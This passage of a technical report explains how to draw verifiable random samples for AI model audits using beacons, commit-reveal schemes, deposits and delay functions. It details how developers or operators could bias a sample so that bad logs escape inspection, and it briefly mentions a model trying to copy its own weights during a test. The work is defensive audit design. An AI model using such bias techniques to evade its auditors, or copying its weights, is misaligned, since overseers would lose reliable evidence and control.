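The article also identifies a less obvious way to cheat. If each case takes the next random number from the stream, an official who chooses the order of the cases also chooses which number each case gets. The order, like the numbering of a pool, must therefore be fixed before the seed exists.

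### Secrets and private weights

A beacon operator that wanted to help a particular developer could learn R before anyone else and compute the sample from it. To prevent this, NIST suggests that the evaluator pick a secret value x and include a commitment to it in S. When R appears, the evaluator derives the seed from R and x, for instance as Hash(S ‖ R ‖ x), and then reveals x or proves in zero knowledge that it used x correctly. Neither party can predict the sample alone, because the operator doesn't know x and the evaluator commits to x before knowing R.

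The two could still collude to predict it. The refinement also lets the evaluator, which sees the sample first, claim to have lost x if it dislikes the result. S should therefore penalize whoever holds x for failing to reveal it, because a second attempt without a penalty would again let the holder choose between draws.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide the weights in a risk-weighted draw. NIST gives the example of selecting government officials for financial audits, where each official's chance of selection depends on private facts such as salary and years in the job. The organiser commits to each official's facts and risk weight, and proves that the weights were calculated from the facts using a published formula and add up to 1. It also commits to running totals of the weights. If three officials have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. A random value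 of 0.64 falls between the first two totals, so it selects the second official. The organiser then proves that this choice matches the commitments, without revealing anyone's weight.

*Accountable Algorithms*, an earlier blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, considers airport searches in which everyone on a secret list is searched, along with 5 per cent of other passengers. A passenger could confirm that the selection was correct without learning whether the list or chance was responsible. An AI evaluator could use either technique to inspect suspicious logs more often without telling the developer which ones it suspects. But the proofs check only the arithmetic, so they would still be valid if someone entered a false salary or left a name off the list.

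### Where the draw fails

Many failures come from how the inputs are formatted. A lottery may report its numbers in the order drawn or in ascending order, and the two strings have different hashes. Eastlake therefore gives rules for sorting, leading zeros, full stops and slashes, and warns that anyone who wants to use international text must work out their own. Joining fields without a separator can also cause errors, because "1" followed by "23" is the same string as "12" followed by "3". Karamuk and colleagues fix the width and byte order of every number, label each kind of input, and publish test cases with the correct outputs.

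No specification can anticipate every problem. If the random source turns out to be ambiguous on the day of the draw, Eastlake can only recommend a reasonable choice and rely on the administrator's good faith, which leaves that draw without a public guarantee. An AI evaluator with more at stake could specify a fallback for each failure it can foresee, such as using the beacon's next value if the chosen one never appears.

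If the pool is not fixed, removing even an unselected item can change the selection. In the worked example, the draw did not select item 1,000. If someone deletes that item, the first pick divides 41,336 by 999 instead of 1,000 and selects item 378 instead of 337, even though the stream of numbers is the same. Eastlake would include people of doubtful eligibility in the published list, never renumber it, and skip anyone who is selected but proves ineligible. He thinks any other "dinking with the list" looks suspicious.

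*A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) offers a more robust design. Its formula computes a score between 0 and 1 for each precinct from the seed and the precinct's own number. For a 5 per cent audit, officials inspect the precincts that score 0.05 or less. Removing one precinct leaves the others' results unchanged, although the sample size varies.

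Even a list that can no longer be changed may omit real entries or include false ones. Lindeman and Stark advise counting the ballots in each selected batch to check the manifest, and warn that an audit may be "mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. In the visa lottery, the operator could enter invented applicants and give any places they won to friends. The holder of a private test set could commit to the hash of a question it has not written, and Karamuk and colleagues note that this would be discovered only if the draw selected that question.

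Unavailable items are the hardest case, because replacing them looks reasonable. NIST acknowledges that a draw may need a procedure for this. Eastlake has the algorithm rank more people than the committee needs, so that the next in line replaces anyone who drops out. That works for volunteers, who rarely have a motive to rig the committee by declining. A developer asked for an incriminating log has a motive to claim it is missing. If 10 of 1,000 logs are bad, a sample of 100 has a 35 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the developer may declare one sampled log unavailable and supply the next on the list, that chance rises to about 73 per cent. Treating missing logs as failures removes this advantage. If some logs really are lost, the developer should have to declare them before R appears, when it does not yet know which losses would help.

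### Fixing the criteria first

A fair sample can still support a misleading result if the evaluator chooses the metric or pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose the evaluator computes 20 independent metrics, each with a 5 per cent chance of making a sound model look faulty. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and the evaluator can report that one. An evaluator that wants to please the developer can instead pick a flattering metric, or lower the pass mark from 90 to 85 per cent after seeing a score of 87.

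The remedy is *preregistration*, which means recording the criteria before seeing any results. Medical researchers adopted it to stop investigators from changing a trial's questions to fit its results. For a model evaluation, the record should cover the metric, the pass mark, the grading method, the number of attempts per question, the treatment of refusals and missing answers, and the rule for stopping or extending the sample. It is simplest to include all this in S. If the details would help the developer prepare, the evaluator can put a salted commitment to the criteria in S and reveal them later.

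A funding appeal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, describes software called PRML that automates part of this. It writes nine fields, including the metric and threshold, into a file, hashes the file and obtains a timestamp from an independent authority. Its developer says this proves only that the criteria came first, not that the result is correct. PRML also has no standard way yet to tie the file to evidence from the evaluation run. A timestamp wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator had registered ten sets of criteria and mentioned only one.

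The developer read all 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule from only three. The appeal also reports that Evaluation Cards, a documentation format for AI benchmarks, includes a preregistration field, which was blank for all 635 benchmarks. The developer is seeking money for a solution and so has an interest in the gap being large. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may well be true, but an outsider who sees only the final report cannot confirm it.

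Preregistration should not stop evaluators from reporting surprises. If a model tries to copy its own weights during an arithmetic test, the evaluator should report it, regardless of the plan. But the evaluator cannot treat the surprise as a failed test with a known error rate, because it did not specify that test in advance. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the evaluator can write a new S with a criterion for that behaviour and draw a fresh sample.

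## Public randomness beacons

In 1983 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed a beacon, a service that would broadcast a fresh random number at fixed intervals so that people who did not trust each other could rely on the same number when making a deal. According to *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025), a beacon should regularly publish uniformly random values that the public agrees on and that attackers can't predict, manipulate or block.

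A beacon with a single operator is easy to build, but an attacker who controls that operator can learn a value early. A distributed beacon divides the work among several organisations, so an attacker must control many of them to do the same.

### One operator

Once a minute, NIST's beacon publishes a *pulse* containing a new 512-bit random value. The value combines the output of at least two separate generators, one based on detecting photons, so a fault in one does not make the value predictable. NIST numbers, time-stamps and signs each pulse, and includes the previous pulse's hash in it.

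These hashes link the pulses into a chain, which makes it hard to change an old pulse without being detected. Suppose that on Wednesday the operator wants to replace Tuesday's noon pulse. The replacement would have a different hash from the one contained in the 12:01 pulse. The operator would therefore have to replace the 12:01 pulse and every pulse since, and anyone who had saved one of the originals could show that the operator had signed two versions of it.

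The chain does not rule out that the operator knew the values in advance. The operator could generate a whole year of pulses in January, sign them with future time stamps and release one a minute, and outsiders would see a valid chain. As a partial remedy, NIST's design allows a pulse to include a public value that nobody could have known earlier. If a pulse contains Tuesday evening's lottery numbers, the operator can't have computed it before the draw. But the operator could still compute all of Wednesday's pulses that night and try a thousand versions of each before choosing one.

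The Hot Lotto fraud shows that an insider can rig a trusted random number generator. Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran Hot Lotto for a group of US states. He put code into the drawing machines that made the winning numbers predictable to him, but only on a few dates each year. In December 2010 he bought a ticket in Iowa that won a $16.5 million jackpot. The lottery never paid, because the people who tried to claim the prize would not say who had bought the ticket. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. Statistical tests of past draws were unlikely to expose him, since the rigged numbers looked as random as any others, and a signed chain of pulses would have recorded those numbers without revealing that they were rigged.

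### How drand makes a random value

The best-known distributed beacon is drand, which a group called the League of Entropy has run since 2019. The group's founders were the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile, according to Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*. Each member runs one or more servers, called nodes. Cloudflare's documentation explains the cryptography.

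The nodes first use *distributed key generation* to create a secret number s that none of them ever sees. To let any t nodes act for the whole group, each node picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 and privately sends node i the polynomial's value at i. Node i adds up the values it receives, including the one from its own polynomial, to get its share, f(i), where f is the sum of all the polynomials. The secret is s = f(0). Any t shares determine f and therefore s, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about s.

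With three nodes and a threshold of two, f is a straight line. If f(x) = 7 + 4x, the secret is 7 and the three shares are 11, 15 and 19. Any two nodes can recover the secret, using a formula that differs for each pair.

| Nodes | Formula for f(0) | With these shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2·f(1) − f(2) | 22 − 15 = 7 |
| 1 and 3 | (3·f(1) − f(3)) / 2 | (33 − 19) / 2 = 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 3·f(2) − 2·f(3) | 45 − 38 = 7 |

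In practice the numbers are about 255 bits long and the nodes calculate modulo a large prime. They also publish a public key K = s·g, where g is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. drand is secure only if nobody can compute s from K.

The nodes can sign each round number without reconstructing s. In quicknet, drand's faster network, each round has a number r, and a public hash function turns r into a point P on the curve. Node i publishes f(i)·P, which is its share of a *BLS signature* (named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham) on r. The formulas in the table also work on these points. For example, nodes 1 and 2 publish 11·P and 15·P, and anyone can compute 2·(11·P) − 15·P = 7·P without learning the number 7. The result, σ = s·P, is the group's signature, and the hash of σ is the round's random value.

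Anyone can check σ with a *pairing*, a function e that takes two points and satisfies e(a·A, b·B) = e(A, B)ᵃᵇ. As *Drand Quicknet Verification* sets out, a valid signature passes the test

e(σ, g) = e(P, K),

because both sides equal e(P, g)ˢ. The outside verifier needs only the round number, the signature and K.

Exactly one signature passes this test for each round, so even if every node conspired, they could not make a different value pass. Other common schemes, such as ECDSA, use a fresh random number for every signature, so a dishonest signer could produce a million valid signatures on the same round number and publish the one whose hash it preferred. drand's nodes have no such choice, because the key has been fixed since the setup, the round number counts up, and any group of t nodes produces the same σ.

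The setup is the exception because, as Bonneau points out, generating the key is itself a random draw that participants might try to bias. This matters little for an AI audit if the evaluator writes the statement S, which fixes the rules of the draw, long after the setup. The seed is a hash of S and the beacon's value together, so nobody could have chosen a key to suit an S that did not yet exist.

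### What colluding nodes could do

A group of nodes that reached the threshold could pool their shares, compute s and then calculate every future value. As drand's announcement of quicknet says, colluders could predict values but not bias them. A sample drawn with the beacon could still be biased, however, because S includes the holder's commitment to the pool, and the holder picks the salt for that commitment. A holder that learned a future value could try different salts, compute the sample each one produces, and publish the commitment that gives the best sample. If 10 of 1,000 logs are bad and the evaluator will draw 100, the holder would need about three attempts on average to find a sample with no bad logs, and the draw would look ordinary to an outside verifier.

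The number of nodes that would have to collude has changed. drand gave the threshold as 12 of 22 nodes in 2023, and Bonneau gave it as 11 of 20 in March 2025. The League now has 15 independent organisations, according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, and asks applicants for experience of running critical infrastructure. If the 20 nodes still exist and belong to those 15 organisations, some organisations run more than one, and the six with the most nodes run 11 between them, enough to reach the threshold. Evaluators therefore need to count organisations as well as nodes to know how many parties they are trusting.

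Former members may also pose a risk. When organisations join or leave, the nodes create new shares of the same secret s, so K stays the same and users don't need to update anything. But if enough of the 2023 nodes kept their old shares, they could reconstruct s today, and nobody can verify that they deleted them. Bonneau notes that this type of beacon can't recover once someone has learned the secret, and advises generating a new key periodically.

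A smaller group could stop the beacon. If 10 of 20 nodes refused to sign, the other 10 would fall short of a threshold of 11. Users would notice the stoppage at once, but they could not tell if someone was predicting the values.

drand's default network publishes a value every 30 seconds and quicknet one every 3 seconds. In the default network the nodes sign the previous signature along with the round number, so the rounds form a chain. This adds little protection against colluders, who could compute the whole chain in advance. In quicknet a verifier can check any round without looking at earlier ones.

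### Quantum measurements

A physical experiment can provide evidence that a value did not exist before a certain moment. The University of Colorado Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which its developers described in *Nature* in June 2025, uses a *Bell test*. A laser at NIST in Boulder creates pairs of entangled photons, whose properties are linked, and sends the two photons in each pair to separate measurement stations 110 metres apart. Each station's measurement setting is selected at random while the photon is still travelling. Under known physics, equipment with predetermined results could match the expected correlations only by signalling faster than light.

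According to Science News' *There’s no cheating this random number generator*, the experiment repeats this 15 million times in about a minute. The university's computers then combine the results with a random value from another public beacon to extract 512 bits. In a 40-day trial, the system ran more than 7,000 times, about once every eight minutes. For each run, the developers put the chance of imperfectly random output below 1 in 18 quintillion.

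That figure applies to people who trust the measurements. An outsider sees only files of results, and a laboratory could invent files with the right statistics. NIST therefore describes Bell tests as giving assurance to those who operate the experiment. CURBy addresses this by having three institutions record the steps in five interlinked hash chains, so that none of them can alter its data undetected after seeing the others' contributions. It protects well against faulty equipment or one dishonest institution, but an outsider must still assume that the institutions did not collude. NIST says that a quantum computer could, in principle, produce randomness that outsiders can certify without controlling the experiment.

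### Block hashes

A blockchain is a public ledger that grows by one block of transactions at a time, and the hash of each new block looks random. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes DanKu, a protocol that uses these hashes to choose machine-learning test data. An organiser offers a reward on the Ethereum blockchain for the best model trained on its data. Without safeguards, the organiser could test the models on fake data, declare them all failures, and keep both the models and the reward.

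The DanKu protocol requires the organiser to divide the data into groups and publish a salted hash of each. It then uses recent block hashes to select 80 per cent of the groups for training, and the rest become the test set. The organiser reveals the training groups immediately and the test groups after competitors have submitted their models. If the organiser never reveals the test groups, the protocol scores the models on the training data so that competitors can still be paid.

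The party that produces a block sees its hash first and can throw the block away. Suppose one hash in ten gives an organiser the split it wants, and the organiser produces a fraction *a* of all blocks. If it discards each of its own blocks that gives the wrong split and waits for another, its chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*a*), which is 12.9 per cent if it produces a quarter of the blocks. It forfeits the reward for each block it discards, so block hashes are safer when little depends on the draw. RANDAO, the mechanism Ethereum now uses to generate random values, also lets a producer influence the result by withholding its contribution.

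DanKu's organiser can more easily influence the selection by choosing when to trigger it. The protocol cancels the contract unless the organiser triggers the selection within five blocks, so the organiser has about five chances. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculate that its chance of getting one particular split is then 11.11 per cent with 10 groups of data and 0.10 per cent with 20. These figures understate the risk, because an organiser may accept any of several splits and can also cancel the contract and recover its reward at any time before it reveals the training data. It can therefore look at the split, cancel, and start again with a new contract as often as it can afford the transaction fees.

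Another flaw in the printed code lets the organiser work out the first training group in advance. The code takes its first random number from the hash of the current block, but Ethereum always returns zero for that hash because the block is not finished. The first training group is therefore the same in every contract with the same number of groups.

### Naming the value in advance

Most operational failures come from ambiguity about which value counts. S should identify the network, the round number and the time. The first round of quicknet was due at 15:09:27 UTC on 23 August 2023, and round r is due 3(r − 1) seconds later, so an evaluator can calculate the number of any future round from its time.

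There should also be a gap between the commitment and the round. *Random winners anyone can check* describes a prize-draw website that uses the first drand round at least five minutes after the list of entrants closes. For a list that closed at 10:45 UTC on 2 December 2026, this was round 34,468,412, due at 10:50. Without such a gap, a clock error could ruin the draw. A holder whose clock runs 20 seconds slow could commit to a pool 10 seconds after the round while believing it was 10 seconds before. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a mistake or a trick. Five minutes covers ordinary clock errors, but a gap of a day is only a small inconvenience for an AI evaluator and gives others time to save copies of S and the commitment. Someone other than the holder should record when the commitment appeared.

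Most users get drand's values from relays, which are servers that pass them on. A relay can't forge a value, but it can serve an old one. If an evaluator asks for the latest value from a relay that stopped updating yesterday, the evaluator receives a genuine signature on a round whose value has been public since then. The verifier must check that the signature is for the round named in S, and must get K from a source other than the relay, since a dishonest relay could supply a false key with false values.

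Networks can also shut down. The League launched one called fastnet on 1 March 2023 and soon found that its signatures did not comply with an internet standard. It launched a replacement, quicknet, that August and planned to shut fastnet down in early 2024. An evaluator that had scheduled an audit using a fastnet round in late 2024 would have had no value to draw with. *future drand*, a project that records drand values on Ethereum, states that its current version expires if drand moves or halts. An evaluator with a multi-year schedule could likewise set an end date, after which it must publish a new S before drawing again.

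### Fallbacks without a second draw

If the chosen beacon value does not appear, using the next one is risky when a single operator runs the beacon, because the operator sees each value before publishing it and can suppress one it dislikes. If an honest draw would produce the operator's preferred sample 10 per cent of the time, one chance to suppress a value raises that to 19 per cent. A fallback is safe only if nobody who might know the missing value can trigger it.

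If a drand value is missing, the evaluator can usually wait for it. The key and the round number already determine the value, so the nodes can still produce the same one after an outage. S might allow two weeks for this. The delay doesn't let anyone choose between samples, as long as the holder can't change the pool in the meantime.

If the value still has not appeared by the deadline, S should direct everyone to a future value from an unrelated source that S named at the start. The switch must depend on a public fact, such as the absence of a valid signature from several named archives, not on the evaluator's claim that its download failed. The fallback must also be final, so nobody may choose between the two samples if the missing value appears a week later.

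Even then, colluders who could both predict and block the first value would get a second draw. A larger fallback sample reduces the benefit of that second draw. With 10 bad logs among 1,000, a sample of 100 misses all of them 35 per cent of the time. A developer working with such colluders would avoid detection 57 per cent of the time if the fallback sample also had 100 logs, but only 42 per cent of the time if it had 200.

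### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about flaws in cryptographic methods now in use online. Researchers at each company had independently discovered such flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken those algorithms or break them completely.

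The signatures drand produces depend on elliptic curves that support pairings. The US National Security Agency has told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, and its advisory includes pairing-based cryptography in a list of older algorithms to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He includes BLS12-381, the curve behind quicknet and drand's default network, in this class despite the 381 in its name, because the relevant size is 255 bits.

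Other readers disagree about how much the list reveals. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident than Valsorda because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same larger curve and the older RSA system. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that some curves are now too weak and that RSA has probably survived, but describes this as reading tea leaves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and says the company was briefed, advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

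More specific warnings followed on 6 December. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that BLS12-381 was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and might be within reach of nation-state attackers, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports the Foundation's statement that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash, a private payment service. Tornado Cash relies on an older curve, BN254. So does evmnet, a drand network that the League launched in 2024, according to drand's *Verifying the quicknet beacons on Ethereum*. If BN254 is the weak part, as seems likely, evaluators should stop using evmnet now.

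An attacker who could compute s from K would have the same power as a colluding threshold of nodes, and could predict all of that network's future values. Replacing members would not help, because K would stay the same. The League would have to generate a new key based on stronger mathematics. Old draws would still verify, since each round would still have only one valid signature. But if the weakness has always existed, verification can't rule out that somebody found it earlier and knew those values in advance.

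drand has no ready replacement. Cloudflare's documentation, last updated in April 2026, lists post-quantum randomness only as something the project would like to investigate. A forum post, *Bringing True Randomness to Polkadot via Quantum Experiment*, reports that NIST's beacon team knew of no beacon based on post-quantum signatures and suggested the Colorado project instead. drand could not simply switch to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard that the NSA recommends. An ML-DSA signer can produce many valid signatures on the same message, so the nodes could once again try several and keep the one they liked.

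Until there is a replacement, an evaluator can combine drand with NIST's beacon by hashing S together with a value from each. Breaking NIST's signature scheme would let an attacker forge pulses but not predict them, because the random values come from physical generators. Each NIST pulse contains a commitment to the random value in the next pulse, so the evaluator should pick a drand round between two pulses and use the value that the second pulse reveals. NIST will then have fixed its value before drand's appears, and could respond to drand's value only by withholding the pulse. The sample stays unpredictable as long as either beacon's value does. For a high-stakes draw, the evaluator can also mix in a secret of its own and include a commitment to it in S.

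## Generating a seed by commit and reveal

An evaluator and a developer who don't trust any randomness beacon can generate the seed themselves by commit-reveal. Each picks a long random secret and publishes a salted commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, they reveal the secrets and combine them into the seed. This requires a secure hash function but not the elliptic-curve cryptography that drand uses.

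The idea comes from *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), in which Alice and Bob, a divorced couple living in different cities, want to toss a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tells him over the phone that he lost, he can't check. Instead, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice then sends x, and Bob confirms that it gives f(x). If f is secure enough, Bob learns nothing from f(x) about whether x is odd, and Alice can't switch to another number after hearing his guess. Only Alice has to commit, because she is already bound to x when Bob guesses.

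To see why one honest party is enough, suppose the secrets are single digits and the seed is the last digit of their sum. The developer picks 7. If the evaluator picks at random, each possible seed comes from exactly one of the evaluator's ten digits, so each has a 10 per cent chance, and the same would be true if the developer had picked 3. In practice the secrets e and d have 256 bits each, and the parties combine them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. They then hash the result with S, the published statement of the draw's rules:

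Z = Hash(S ‖ (e ⊕ d)).

The argument requires the dishonest party to choose its secret without knowing the honest party's secret, to stick to it, and to reveal it. A commitment ensures the first two, except that a developer could copy the evaluator's commitment, wait for the evaluator to open it, and then copy the opening. The two secrets would be identical, so their XOR would be zero and the developer would have known the seed from the start. Each party should therefore include its own name in the hash, so that the other party cannot open a copy of its commitment.

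The honest party also needs a good source of randomness, because Bonneau points out that a joint value is no better than the participants' own random number generators. Outside verifiers have no protection if both parties are dishonest. An evaluator and a developer who both want a clean result can privately try pairs of secrets until one gives a harmless sample, then commit to that pair. An outsider who suspects this has to contribute a third secret or insist that the parties mix in a beacon value.

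### The last party to reveal

A party that has committed to a value can still refuse to reveal it. If the evaluator reveals e first, the developer can compute the sample before deciding whether to reveal d. If the developer dislikes the sample, it can withhold d and falsely claim to have lost it in a disk failure.

Suppose the developer wants to prevent a particular log from appearing in a 10 per cent sample, and a refusal leads to a new, independent draw. The developer refuses only if the first sample contains the log, so the evaluator inspects the log only if both samples contain it. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the loss needed to deter cheating rises from nine times the gain to 99 times. If the rules allow a new draw after every refusal, the developer can keep refusing until it gets a sample without the log.

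Computing the seed without the missing secret is no better, because the developer can still choose between two samples, one drawn with its secret and one without. If there are more contributors and the developer controls the last k secrets to be revealed, perhaps through subsidiaries that joined the draw, it can choose among 2ᵏ samples by revealing or withholding each secret. The table assumes 1,000 logs and a sample of 100.

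| Secrets the developer can withhold | Samples to choose from | Chance of inspecting one particular log | Chance of finding any of ten bad logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 43% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.000001% | 3% |

### Cleve's limit

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages can remove the problem entirely, even one that reveals the secrets a bit at a time. Suppose two parties exchange r rounds of messages to agree on a random bit, and each must end up with a bit even if the other goes silent. If their bits always match when both follow the protocol, one party can shift the chance that the other's bit is 1 by at least 1/(8r + 2) from 50 per cent. That is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 points for 100. Getting the bias below one in a million would take at least 125,000 rounds.

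A party can cheat by quitting at the right time, without breaking any cryptography or sending a false message. At every stage, each party has a default bit that it would settle on if the other stopped replying. Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so for fair bits they match half the time. By the end they always match, so some message along the way must make a match noticeably more likely. A party about to send such a message can look at its own default, continue for another round if it likes the bit, and quit immediately if it doesn't. Cleve listed 4r + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and showed that their average bias reaches the limit, so at least one of them must reach it.

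The theorem extends to larger groups if half of the members may be cheating. If cheaters are a minority, protocols with negligible bias exist. For two parties, Cleve described a protocol that tosses many coins in turn and takes the majority, so that quitting spoils only one toss. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, and Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that nobody improved on that rate for more than two decades. Cryptographers have since found a two-party protocol that matches Cleve's 1/r limit.

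The theorem need not apply to an audit, because it assumes that the honest party must produce a result whatever happens and that a cheat can work out the result before it has to send its next message. The first assumption can fail in an audit because the evaluator can declare the draw void and blame the developer.

### Ethereum's RANDAO

The Ethereum blockchain continuously runs a version of commit-reveal. Its validators, who each deposit a stake of at least 32 ether, take turns adding blocks in 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. Whoever adds a block also signs the epoch's number, and the protocol XORs the hash of that signature into a running value called RANDAO. The value at the end of an epoch determines which validators get the slots two epochs later. Each validator has only one valid signature for a given epoch, so its key works as a standing commitment. It can only publish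 the block or skip it, and skipping forfeits the reward.

An operator whose validators hold the last two slots of an epoch can compute four possible random values and pick the one that gives it the most future slots. In *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024), Alpturer and Weinberg calculated the most an operator could gain from this kind of manipulation. In *Forking the RANDAO* (January 2025), Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues added a second method, in which the operator secretly builds an alternative branch of the chain and uses it to remove an honest validator's block, along with that validator's contribution to the random value.

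| Share of total stake | Share of slots by withholding | Share of slots by withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |

These gains are modest, since an honest operator's share of the slots would equal its share of the stake. They also seem mostly theoretical so far. Nagy and colleagues searched two years of Ethereum's records, up to October 2024, and found no statistically significant sign of manipulation. Lido, the largest staking operator, had 47,694 opportunities to withhold. In 12,883 of the epochs in which it published every block, it would have done better by skipping at least one.

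Establishing this took thousands of epochs because a single skipped block proves nothing. Nobody else can compute the value that the missing signature would have produced, so a block skipped to manipulate the draw looks the same as one missed because of an internet outage. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when a developer claims to have lost its secret, and a yearly audit will never supply enough cases for a statistical test.

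The modest figures also shouldn't reassure an evaluator because they count every slot as equally valuable, and in an audit one sample may be worth far more to the developer than another. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) recalculated the gains for operators who earn more from some slots than from others. An operator with 35 per cent of the stake can raise its income by 5.6 per cent if all blocks pay the same. It can gain at least 13.6 per cent if five or more blocks in a row bring a large bonus, as they might for someone manipulating a price feed. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, warn that operators might band together temporarily if they foresaw one especially lucrative slot. An evaluator that took its seed from RANDAO would create such a slot. The developer would not need a stake of its own, since it could pay an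 operator to skip a block.

### Making refusal unprofitable

The cheapest remedy is a *deposit*. Each party pays one in along with its commitment and loses it if it doesn't reveal. To see how large it must be, let F be what the developer loses if the evaluator catches it, D the deposit, and p the chance that a second draw would catch it too. Once the developer sees that the first sample is bad, revealing costs F and refusing costs D + pF on average. Refusal doesn't pay if

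D ≥ (1 − p)F.

If failing the audit would cost $100 million and p is 10 per cent, the deposit must be $90 million. That ties up a lot of capital, and Bonneau notes that the rule must also punish participants whose equipment really did fail. He adds that an attacker's possible gain is hard to bound if several decisions depend on the same random value, which is a good reason to make a separate seed for each audit.

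Penalties can at least be lighter for accidents. Alpturer and colleagues tested a penalty scheme for Ethereum that covers only the last eight slots of an epoch. The penalty for skipping the last of these slots is eight times the penalty for skipping the first, and skipping several brings a larger penalty than the separate penalties combined. With large enough penalties, honest behaviour becomes almost the best strategy, while small operators who miss 1 or 2 per cent of their slots at random pay little. An audit contract could apply the same principle. A party that withdraws before anyone has revealed a secret has learned nothing, so its penalty can be small, but a party that withdraws after seeing the other's secret should pay the full penalty.

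*Threshold recovery* prevents a party from affecting the result by refusing to reveal its secret. Each party splits its secret into shares, like those of drand's key, so that others can reconstruct it if the owner withholds it. Two parties can't do this alone, because a share that let the evaluator reconstruct d after a refusal would also let it learn d too early. They need trustees, for example five, any three of whom can recover a secret. The parties then have to assume that no three trustees collude and that at least three remain available. They should hand over the shares only after both commitments are public, since a developer that obtained e before committing could choose d to produce any value of e ⊕ d. *Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes making Ethereum's version less vulnerable by having a committee jointly produce each slot's contribution. An operator with k final slots would then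 have only k + 1 possible outcomes to choose from instead of 2ᵏ.

A *delay function* avoids the other assumption in Cleve's theorem by making the result slow to compute. A typical one squares a number x repeatedly, giving x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, in a mathematical setting where nobody knows a shortcut. Each squaring needs the previous answer, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) also produces a short proof that lets others check the answer quickly.

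With a verifiable delay function (VDF), the parties don't need commitments. They publish their secrets before a deadline, and the VDF computes the seed from all of them. Suppose the evaluator publishes e at 11:55, the deadline is noon, and the function takes an hour. The developer has five minutes to choose a d that gives a good sample, but would need an hour to test one. If its hardware might be ten times faster than the public's, an hour is barely long enough, because the developer could test a candidate in six minutes. Somebody also has to run the computation. The Chia blockchain has used a VDF since 2021, so the technique is practical, but Bonneau cautions that VDFs rest on relatively new cryptographic assumptions. That is a bigger drawback since the disclosures of December 2026.

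Fairness among dishonest participants requires some form of delay. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, 2024) proved that any protocol that gets around Cleve's limit implies a weak delay function. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proved that delay functions are also sufficient, even if only one participant is honest.

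The Bicorn protocol avoids the wait when everyone reveals their values. It uses *timed commitments*, which anyone can force open with a long computation. If someone refuses to reveal, the others can run the computation and get the same seed, so refusing only delays the result. All parties must commit before anyone has time to force a commitment open. If the evaluator's commitment takes a day to force open and the developer has a week to reply, the developer can extract e first and then choose d to get a seed it prefers.

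Commit-Reveal², a design for blockchains, makes it uncertain who will reveal last, but the last revealer still has the same power. The parties commit in two layers. Opening the outer layer sets a random order in which they then reveal their secrets. With two parties, the developer would reveal last half the time, so the log it wanted to hide would have a 5.5 per cent chance of being inspected on average, compared with 1 per cent if the developer always revealed last and 10 per cent in an honest draw. Randomising the order is too weak a protection alone, and the design adds financial penalties and a recovery procedure for when someone stops cooperating.

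### When both parties can go to court

Most of these techniques were designed for networks of strangers, where there may be nobody to sue. The first question in Bonneau's decision chart for designers is whether the participants' economic incentives are clear. If they are, the recommended approach is to punish participants who refuse to reveal. An evaluator and a developer know each other's identities and can sign a contract, so punishment is the obvious first option for them.

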